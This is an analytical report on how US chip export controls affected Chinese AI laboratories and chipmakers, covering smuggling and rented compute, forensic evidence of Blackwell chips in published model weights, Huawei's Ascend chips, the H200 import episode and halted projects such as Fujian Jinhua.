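The first source was chips that American rules still allowed. Chinese companies could buy H800s until the 2023 revision covered them, and DeepSeek was still training on H800s after that. China then imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States required licences in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. By Epoch AI's count, those H20s had the same total processing rate as about 220,000 H100s. More than ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, later obtained approval to buy the stronger H200, but The Indian Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong because Chinese regulators have not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak processing rate as an H100, so the chips waiting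 in Hong Kong have more than twice the computing power of all those H20s.

Companies also stockpiled chips. Tencent was the first to order the H800, and in November 2023 Lau said it had enough for its Hunyuan models, according to Deng's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*. DIGITIMES reported at the time that he expected the stock to last "at least a few more generations". In May 2025 he again expected it to last for "a few more generations". Yet in October 2026 news emerged that Tencent had rented 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle, a deal that Oracle abandoned in November, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*. The stockpile had kept Hunyuan going, but it was evidently too small for Tencent's next plans.

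Renting abroad gave companies access to chips they could not import. Alibaba and Tencent both used such capacity, and Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* reports that Alibaba, a major investor in Moonshot, helped it get access to technology. In July 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had used GB300s, a Blackwell product, in Thailand and had also acquired servers containing them. It was apparently legal then to rent the chips but not to buy them for use in China.

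Smugglers also brought chips into China in breach of the controls. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations account for almost 300,000, which Epoch AI put at a quarter of the computing power China had obtained legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of the country's total on the central estimate, and between 19 and 57 per cent across the range. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* attributes a figure of two million smuggled chips to Epoch AI, but the April report gives about 466,000. Two million is closer to the total computing power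 in China that the report implies.

By the same estimates, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3 per cent of the world's stock of compute, so China as a whole had roughly 9 per cent. The American laboratory xAI alone had about 3 per cent. China's share excludes capacity rented abroad, so Chinese laboratories could use more than that, at least until the November rule.

More efficient methods let the laboratories do more with these chips. Lau pointed out that doubling the efficiency of inference (running a trained model) has the same effect as doubling the number of chips used for it. He also said in 2025 that Tencent was moving away from the American belief in ever larger training clusters, because smaller ones could produce very good results. A laboratory might have chosen smaller clusters without any controls, but the half-size project in the earlier worked example would look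 the same. Efficiency helps Chinese laboratories continue more than it helps them catch up, since American laboratories can also adopt published methods and run them on more chips.

### Blackwell traces in published weights

Claims that Chinese laboratories trained on banned chips used to rest on unnamed sources and intelligence that outsiders could not check. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reported that an American official made this claim about DeepSeek in early 2026, and The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* put the number of chips at several thousand. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published technical evidence from the models.

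DePue's method relies on the random numbers that developers fill a model with before training. These numbers usually come from a generator called Philox, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or "seed". The chip divides the work of filling the model among its processor cores, so the number of cores affects where each value ends up. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 cores for Hopper chips, 148 for Blackwell's B series and 152 for its GB series. Training changes most of the values, but some survive, such as those for words that never occurred in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that would reproduce the surviving values.

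Six models matched Blackwell: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, the start-up MiniMax's MiniMax-M3, and Ling-3.1-flash from the payments company Ant Group. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a physical B300, a Blackwell chip, reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights bit for bit, while an H100, a Hopper chip, reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. A rented GB200, also a Blackwell chip, reproduced Kimi K3's 13 surviving rows. The method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

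This is good evidence about which chips generated the six models' starting values, but weaker evidence about which chips trained them, because a developer could do the two steps on different machines. DePue's report, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), says the result "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips trained the models. The weights also do not show where the chips were or who owned them. Mahadik notes in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (2026) that the chips could have been in Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to export Blackwell chips and Chinese companies could rent them.

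An engineer could also configure an AMD chip, the MI300X, to produce a similar pattern. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five models. The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the result, but that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The public code lacks data for V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro.

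DePue also estimated that Kimi K3 was trained on about 4,500 Blackwell chips and V4-Pro on about 3,000, each for two to three months. He based these estimates on each model's size and assumptions about its training data, and he is not confident in them. If they are right, and the chips ran at 40 per cent of a B200's peak rate, K3 took roughly 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations and V4-Pro 1.4 to 2.1 × 10²⁵. K3's cluster would be more than 13 times the size that the new remote-access rule allows without a licence. The same run would take 2 to 3.5 years on a cluster at that limit.

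Each of the two clusters would have cost $200 million to $300 million. Tencent spent the equivalent of about $12 billion in a single quarter, so money was probably a smaller obstacle than access to chips for the largest Chinese companies. Some laboratories had moved to the newer generation, but the latest models DePue examined from Tencent, Alibaba and Zhipu still carried Hopper patterns, which suggests these companies were still using older chips. The method needs published weights, so it does not cover Alibaba's best recent models.

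### How developers responded to new rules

Jin and colleagues studied the programmers and researchers who build on the laboratories' models. They used records from GitHub, where programmers share code in "repositories". Anyone who wants to adapt a repository can "fork" it, which copies it to their own account. They counted weekly forks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the first chip controls that October, the revision of October 2023 and the package of December 2024. They followed each repository for five weeks around each event and measured changes from the week before the event.

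Forks of repositories for large language models rose by an average of 0.143 per repository per week among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. Subtracting the American rise leaves a difference of 0.131 and removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as a new model that interested everyone. Jin and colleagues also made the same comparison for repositories unrelated to language models and subtracted that result, which removes any general increase in Chinese programming activity. The effect is small for a single repository, about one extra fork every seven weeks, but it applies across many repositories.

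They also searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms about saving computing power, such as model compression, cheaper training and running models on phones. After the 2022 controls, China's output of papers on these subjects grew relative to America's. Jin and colleagues argue that restrictions make open models more valuable, because developers can run and adapt them without depending on a foreign supplier.

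They describe their findings as associations, and there are good reasons not to treat them as causal. One of the four events, the CHIPS Act, mainly subsidised American chipmaking and did not restrict Chinese laboratories in the way the other three did. The five weeks after it also overlap with the five weeks before the October 2022 controls, so some days count as both the aftermath of the Act and the baseline for the controls. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 package, and a burst of interest in a new Chinese model would look the same in the data as a response to the package.

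The country labels are also rough. Jin and colleagues inferred each developer's country from the time of the fork, assigning forks up to 17:00 to China and later ones to the United States. If the times are in universal time, as in GitHub's public archive, the Chinese group includes forks made throughout Europe's working day and during the morning in New York. The results are also less certain because the statistical tests treat repositories as independent evidence, when all of them were exposed to the same events. There were only four events, and a coincidence at one of them could affect thousands of repositories at once.

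The result on research topics has a different weakness, because it relies on counts of papers and China's total output of AI papers was growing faster than America's. According to the methods section, it measures how the gap between the numbers of Chinese and American papers on each topic changed from the third quarter of 2022 (a figure caption gives 2020, but the sample starts in 2022). Suppose each country published 1,000 AI papers in a quarter, including 100 on efficiency. If China's output then doubled on every topic and America's stayed the same, China would be 100 efficiency papers ahead, but efficiency would still make up a tenth of its research. Comparing each topic's share of a country's papers would give better evidence of a shift in emphasis.

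Even a perfect version of the study would be weak evidence about whether DeepSeek or Tencent chose to continue, because a fork shows only that someone copied some code, which takes seconds and is free. The study does show that a large community around open models kept growing while the controls tightened, and a laboratory that publishes its weights can draw on that community's work.

### The gap to American models

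All six companies could keep going and still fall further behind. The most careful recent comparison is of hacking ability, which the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested together in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the results for Kimi K3. In the first test, ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in a widely used piece of browser software into working attacks. In the second, it must break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

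| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks with the most serious outcome (attacker can run any code) | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full completions of the network attack | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench overall, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24 per cent. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum performance, so ordinary users would not get the same results from them. The overall estimate of K3's cyber ability is based on that one benchmark, and these models' hacking ability may not reflect their ability in other areas.

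The gap looks much smaller on more general tests. Mint reported in 2025 that Kimi K2 beat an OpenAI model at coding and an Anthropic model on science questions, and Abiri cites a gap of only 2 per cent between Chinese and American systems. The tests differ in length as well as subject, and a model that makes slightly more mistakes may score almost as well on short questions but fail a task that requires dozens of correct steps in a row. For example, a model that is 99 per cent reliable per step completes 32 steps without an error 72 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that is 95 per cent reliable. Two models four points apart on a short test could therefore differ greatly in practical use.

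Neither result shows how much of the gap the controls caused. Chinese laboratories would probably have had fewer chips than their American rivals anyway, because American companies attracted far more investment after 2022. China's 9 per cent share of the world's computing power is also a national total, while a model's performance depends on how much computing power one laboratory can use in a single training run.

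### Failed controls, or controls not yet tested

People who think the controls failed can point to four years of progress by the restricted companies. DeepSeek produced R1, a rival to the best American systems, on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules, and Moonshot built one of the largest open-weight models in the world. They argue that the United States gave up sales and encouraged China to become self-sufficient without stopping anyone. The record supports them if the purpose of the controls was to end frontier training in China.

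The Asia Society's analysis defends the controls on the grounds that they were meant to create friction. Chinese companies have had to use worse chips or rent abroad, and they were short of capacity when demand was growing fastest. The waiting lists and Tencent's delay support this argument, which concerns pace and market share and doesn't imply that any laboratory will stop.

Another argument is that China's laboratories were never completely cut off from advanced chips. They bought H800s and H20s legally, rented Blackwell chips in other countries and probably obtained a third of the country's computing power from smugglers. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that it made no sense to bar Chinese companies from using chips in mainland China and then let them do whatever they wanted in Malaysia. If the best Chinese models of 2026 depended on Blackwell chips, their success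 is weak evidence of what the same laboratories could do without them.

This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it could excuse any result, because its supporters can attribute every new Chinese model to chips that got through. Enforcement is also part of a policy, so if a government cannot in practice stop the smuggling and renting of chips, the effect of a strict denial is of limited interest. Some of the work may not need American chips at all. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform, found in May 2026 only one notable laboratory, Zhipu, that had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

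The end of the grace period in February 2027 will be the closest thing yet to a test. If rented Blackwell capacity was essential, the next models from DeepSeek and Moonshot should fall further behind schedule than those from laboratories that relied on older or domestic chips. Before the rule, Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips for its next model, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*. The comparison will be hard to interpret if Beijing releases the H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about the same time, since they would add roughly a third to the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

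## Did the controls make China build AI chips it would otherwise have bought?

Chinese laboratories have kept training models on Nvidia's chips wherever they could get them, but Huawei and other Chinese suppliers provide a growing share of the chips going into Chinese data centres. The Chinese state decided to fund a domestic chip industry years before the broad American controls, but Chinese AI companies bought little from that industry until the controls made Nvidia's chips scarce. The controls therefore explain the companies' purchases much better than they explain the state's investment. Since 2025 Beijing has also limited imports of Nvidia's chips, so American policy is no longer the only reason for the switch.

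### Chinese chip policy before the controls

China set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund in 2014. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for breakthroughs in general-purpose chips that matter for national information security. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which included research on AI chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, cites the fund and the industrial plans in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) as proof that the controls did not cause China's drive for self-sufficiency. The paper dates the first American chip controls to after 2019.

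The dates show that the controls didn't start the drive, but the controls may have enlarged it. The fund's first round raised about 139 billion yuan. The second raised about 204 billion in October 2019, five months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. The third raised 344 billion in May 2024, nineteen months after the first broad chip rules. We would expect larger rounds if each restriction raised the strategic value of a domestic industry (R in the continuation rule). However, newer chip factories also cost more than older ones, and five months is a short time to arrange a round as large as the second, so some of the increase was probably coming anyway.

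Companies' purchases are more informative. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate supporters, writes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago. By then, seven years of official support through the fund had not persuaded these companies to give up Nvidia, presumably because the Chinese alternatives were worse. We can't know whether Beijing would have forced a switch later as domestic chips improved, but there had been no sign of a rapid one.

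### Making Huawei's chips without TSMC

Before the restrictions, Huawei already designed its own chips, including the Ascend series for AI and the Kirin series for phones, and paid TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, based in Taiwan, to manufacture them. In May 2020, a year after listing Huawei, the United States extended the licence requirement to foreign factories that use American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, which was years behind TSMC. New phones with Kirin chips did not return to the market until August 2023, according to *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article also reports Huawei's figure of more than 100 million Kirin-based devices shipped since then.

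Huawei had no reason to choose a worse factory while TSMC would still serve it, so in this case the restriction clearly caused domestic substitution. But the substitution was incomplete, and some of the Ascend processors that people counted as Chinese in those years were partly made by TSMC in Taiwan. In 2024, analysts took apart an Ascend processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside, and TSMC cut off Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that had ordered a matching chip.

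SMIC makes Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology that prints the finest circuit patterns and that the controls keep out of China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, from May 2026, reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor. TSMC takes about three months for a similar process. SMIC is therefore slow to respond when demand rises.

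The Asia Society analysis estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and that its yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) is about a third of TSMC's. The extra 40 to 50 per cent must be the cost per wafer, because a yield that low would by itself triple the cost of each working chip. Each working chip would then cost 4.2 to 4.5 times as much as TSMC's (1.4 × 3 to 1.5 × 3). The analysis gives no source for either estimate. The press reported almost identical figures in early 2024, so SMIC may have improved since.

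Despite these handicaps, Huawei aimed to produce about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026. It expected $12 billion in revenue from AI processors, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware expected output to fall short of demand, and Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up. Besides working factories, Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory for each AI processor, and it is unclear how fast the Chinese memory maker CXMT can increase production of it.

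SMIC's quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time between April and June 2026, when its factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity and it told customers to expect higher prices (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue reached $3.19 billion in the next quarter, 90.8 per cent of it from China, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

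Most of this success comes from older technology. The AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive credited for the growth were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which support AI processors but are much easier to make. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) concludes that China has shown it can make money from older processes but has not closed the gap in lithography, precision measurement and the most advanced chips.

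### What Chinese data centres bought

The research firm IDC counted shipments of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, in China in the first half of 2026. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives the results. The 2025 figures below, except Huawei's, are calculated from the percentage changes. Nvidia's chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), and Huawei's Ascend chips fall into IDC's other category.

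| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1,210,000 | 678,000 |
| Huawei | more than 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All GPUs | about 1,340,000 | 991,000 |
| All other accelerators | about 565,000 | 1,016,000 |
| Total | about 1,900,000 | 2,008,000 |

Chinese suppliers shipped enough chips to replace the missing Nvidia ones, and total shipments rose by about 5 per cent. It is unclear whether they also replaced the lost computing power, because IDC counts weak and strong chips equally. The comparison may also exaggerate Nvidia's decline, since Chinese companies bought large numbers of H20s in early 2025, before Washington required licences.

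Nvidia's remaining share in China is disputed. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said in spring 2026 that it had dropped to zero, while IDC found 34 per cent. Huang may have been referring only to licensed data-centre chips, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. In the autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu claimed that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but Nvidia was ahead in IDC's figures for the first half of the year.

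Many buyers use both Nvidia and Chinese chips. Alibaba has ordered chips from Nvidia and also designs its own, which more than 650 outside customers were using through its cloud by August, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). A company can develop a model on Nvidia's chips and then use Chinese ones to answer some of its users' questions, so buying Chinese chips doesn't mean a laboratory has found a replacement for Nvidia's in every use.

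### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek has come closest to testing how good the replacement chips are. Inference is easier than training because a data centre can divide users' requests among many small groups of chips. In training, thousands of chips must work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up the whole run.

DeepSeek has confirmed that it uses Huawei's chips for inference. In September 2026 it announced that it had developed programming tools for the Ascend platform with Huawei's support, and that the two companies had built a system linking 128 Ascend 950 chips, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). In December it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips in its own service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference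 code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The code is much stronger evidence than a press release because other developers can inspect and reuse it. It also makes switching to Ascend easier, since software written for Nvidia's CUDA platform is one of the main things that keep developers on Nvidia's chips.

The evidence on training is weaker. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed, and gone back to Nvidia for training. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model had been post-trained on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, the generation before the 950. Huawei led the team that did this, according to James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines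 an existing model and usually takes far less computing than creating one. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, judged that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Huawei Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the report to the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources. Huawei has said that it expects its systems to be widely used for training in 2027, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

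DeepSeek's V4 shows how work is currently divided between Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's Ascend chips for inference. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek optimised V4 for Ascend and gave Huawei early access to it, but not Nvidia or AMD. Yet the random numbers left in V4's weights match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the model that did most to promote Huawei's hardware was probably trained on American chips. Ascend chips are still valuable to Chinese laboratories even if they are only good for inference, because the laboratories' worst shortages have been in serving users, and every request that runs on Ascend frees Nvidia capacity for training.

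Tom's Hardware places Huawei's 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, but it also reports that the memory Huawei has developed runs at up to 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100's and 4.8 for the H200's. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips to reach about 300,000 trillion operations a second. That is roughly 780 trillion per chip, or about four-fifths of an H100 if both figures refer to 16-bit numbers. The system uses nearly four times as much electricity as Nvidia's comparable one, but this matters less in China because, as Castro notes, electricity there is cheap.

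### The H200 episode

If Chinese companies had bought domestic chips only because of the American controls, relaxing the controls should have brought them back to Nvidia. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. Chinese companies ordered more than two million for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026, up from 85 billion in 2025, if Beijing allowed it. Chinese companies clearly still wanted Nvidia's chips, though two million may overstate how many, because buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need.

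Beijing had not approved any purchases at that point. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that officials had held emergency meetings about whether to let the chips in, and that one proposal would have required buyers to take a set proportion of Chinese chips with each H200. Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February but had delivered none by May. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to contradictory rules: Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

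In July Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips for training, The Information reported. According to that report, as relayed in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while the 600,000 in Hong Kong were still held up by China's import approvals rather than by the American cap of almost 900,000.

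Nvidia had $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Financial Express cautions that this figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200. If all of it came from H200s at the reported price of about $27,000, it would represent roughly 89,000 chips, which is consistent with deliveries of about 10,000 chips to each of eight or nine companies. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so most of them can't have been part of that quarter's licensed sales. It is unclear from the reports who owns them.

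Prices are the best evidence of what companies wanted. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. A worldwide shortage of computing power may explain part of the rise, but sellers could not have charged that much if Chinese companies had been content with domestic chips. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, which American rules still allow. Demand returned when Washington relaxed the rules, but Beijing kept most of the chips out.

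The chips that Beijing was holding back in Hong Kong had more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, and China's own AI laboratories were short of computing power at the time. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in those six months. Even on the generous assumption that each matched a 910C, together they had the computing power of about 450,000 H100s.

Industrial policy fits the details best. Officials feared that imports would slow the domestic chip industry. The July guidance allowed H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but steered inference towards Chinese suppliers. This is roughly what a government would do to protect its chipmakers without crippling its laboratories.

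Security fears may also have contributed. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Telling companies to keep Nvidia's hardware abroad is consistent with these fears, but allowing leading laboratories to train their models on H200s is harder to reconcile with them, unless officials considered a small number of chips an acceptable risk.

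Beijing could also have been bargaining. The American approval had followed trade negotiations between the two countries, and China could agree to release the stockpile at the border in return for a concession. A release that coincided with a trade agreement would support this explanation. But bargaining doesn't easily explain why officials distinguished between training and inference.

Under all three explanations, the controls could have had a lasting effect. FDD notes that after Washington allowed the H20 again in August 2025, Chinese official guidance treated access as temporary and warned companies not to rely on American chips. Given the earlier reversals, the warning was reasonable. A restriction can reduce imports even after it ends if the buyer's government expects another one. Before 2022, Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency but still let its companies buy Nvidia's best products.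 By 2026, it had experienced four years of controls and also had a Huawei chip worth protecting. The effects of these two factors can't be separated in this episode, particularly since the controls had helped create Huawei's market.

Nvidia's unexplained halt in November is weak evidence about whether Chinese companies still wanted its chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that, in the same week, Nvidia removed Huang, the strongest advocate of sales to China, and was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls, while the US government was tightening the rules on data centres abroad. Any of these changes could have ended the shipments even if Chinese companies had wanted more.

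### Comparing restricted and unrestricted fields

The H200 episode concerns one product. Researchers have looked for wider effects by comparing technologies and firms that American policy affected to different degrees.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, divided patents into 39,076 technology fields and tracked them monthly from 2015 to 2020. They used foreign patent applications in China to measure knowledge flowing in, and Chinese applications abroad to measure knowledge flowing out. They then used a statistical method called the classifier-lasso to group fields that had responded similarly to the growing conflict between the two countries. They found no significant effect on the flow between China and the United States across all fields together, but a highly significant fall in a limited number of them. The affected fields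 tended to depend more on basic science, to be areas of concentrated American strength, and to have a narrower gap between the two countries.

This suggests that the early restrictions blocked particular technologies more than they caused a general separation. But the data end before the chip rules of October 2022, and the period includes tariffs, investment reviews and the start of the pandemic, so the study can't isolate the effect of export controls. Patent applications also reflect where companies want legal protection, so an American firm that expects to lose its Chinese customers may stop applying for patents in China even if Chinese engineers learn just as much from its work. The study also doesn't show whether Chinese firms in the affected fields did more research of their own.

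In a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani and colleagues found that after the United States restricted sales to particular Chinese firms, the American companies that had supplied them became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that were not restricted. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock-market value. Their Chinese customers therefore had a reason to find other sources even where the law still allowed the trade. But databases of supply relationships mostly cover large listed companies, and the study measures harm to American sellers much better than it measures what Chinese buyers did next.

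Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier research papers. The share of matched phrases that came from Chinese papers rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent. China's share passed the American share in 2021, before the broad chip controls. Patents in semiconductors and AI followed the same pattern, though high-performance computing patents still drew slightly more on American papers than on Chinese ones in 2025.

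The trend began before the controls, so they can't have started it. Chen and Esposito do not compare restricted fields with unrestricted ones, so their figures can't show whether the controls sped it up. The measure would also rise if Chinese scientists published more, since a common phrase would then turn up in more Chinese papers even if inventors were still reading the American ones. Scientific knowledge is also only part of what a chipmaker needs, because Chinese engineers who understand extreme ultraviolet lithography still need a machine that does it.

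### Self-reliance, or worse chips at a critical time

Castro believes the controls backfired by convincing Chinese companies and officials that they had to become self-sufficient. He accepts that the controls caused delays and forced companies to use less capable technology, but he expects them to eventually produce a stronger competitor. According to the Asia Society analysis, the switch to inferior hardware at a critical time is part of the friction the controls were meant to create, and Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls began.

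Despite their disagreement, both accounts assume that Chinese companies would have bought more Nvidia chips without the controls, and the H200 orders support that assumption. FDD argues both that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway and that the controls left its AI companies with weaker domestic chips. These claims conflict if official policy alone would have produced the same switch, because the controls would then not be responsible for the weaker chips. The claims are consistent only if the state's plans came first and the controls then forced companies to follow them sooner than they wanted.

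Castro points to the growing market share of Chinese chipmakers, but they gained it in a market where American rules exclude Nvidia's best chips and Chinese rules exclude most of the rest. The price of the 950PR reportedly rose by about 20 per cent in 2026 as demand grew after V4's release. That shows how few alternatives buyers had, but it is weak evidence of whether Huawei could compete with Nvidia in an open market. The software that DeepSeek has published supports Castro's case better, because developers can keep using it whatever happens to the controls.

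The disagreement is about timing. Chinese companies have had to work with weaker chips since 2022, while the benefits of a stronger domestic industry will mostly come later. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* reports that Huawei plans to have its next chip, the Ascend 960, ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, with successors in 2028 and 2029. If the companies that lead in AI during these years keep their customers and their technical advantage, as the Asia Society expects, even a good Chinese chip in 2029 will arrive too late to make up for the years of weaker chips. If later entrants can catch up as quickly as DeepSeek did with R1, the delay will matter much less, and the United States will have helped finance a rival to Nvidia.

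## Which restricted projects stopped, and did the restrictions stop them?

DeepSeek, Tencent and Huawei all carried on, but looking only at companies that still operate would miss any that the restrictions closed. In 2018, American restrictions halted two Chinese hardware companies, the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, though both later resumed. Among AI model developers, 01.AI and Baichuan retreated most clearly from the frontier. The reasons on record have more to do with money and competition than with chips, and some American start-ups that faced no chip restrictions gave up in much the same way.

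### Fujian Jinhua and ZTE

Jinhua was building a factory for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, partly with money from the Fujian provincial government. The United States put it on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. The US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) describes the company as "nearing completion" of substantial production capacity. The department said it listed Jinhua because this output, probably based on American technology, threatened the firms that supply memory for American military systems. The listing required a licence for every item subject to American export rules, with a presumption that applications would be denied, according to International Trade Compliance Update.

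Jinhua's project halted before it reached volume production because its chip factory was still being fitted out and needed its foreign suppliers every day. It depended on American machines and the engineers who install and maintain them, and on the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC for its manufacturing process. Within days of the listing, the American toolmakers called their engineers home and UMC suspended its work. Jinhua could not have stockpiled the engineers' help or UMC's, and no Chinese supplier could replace either at the time.

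The listing cut Jinhua's chance of success (p) almost to zero. The project was nearly finished and most of the money was already spent, so the cost to complete (C) was low, which favors continuing under the continuation rule. But when p is zero, no commercial or strategic value is large enough to justify going on.

Jinhua also had legal trouble. Lawfare recounts that the American memory maker Micron sued Jinhua and UMC in December 2017, alleging that they had poached engineers and taken trade secrets. The Justice Department announced criminal charges against both companies in the week of the listing. UMC might have withdrawn because of the charges alone, but nobody had accused the toolmakers of anything, so the licence requirement better explains their departure.

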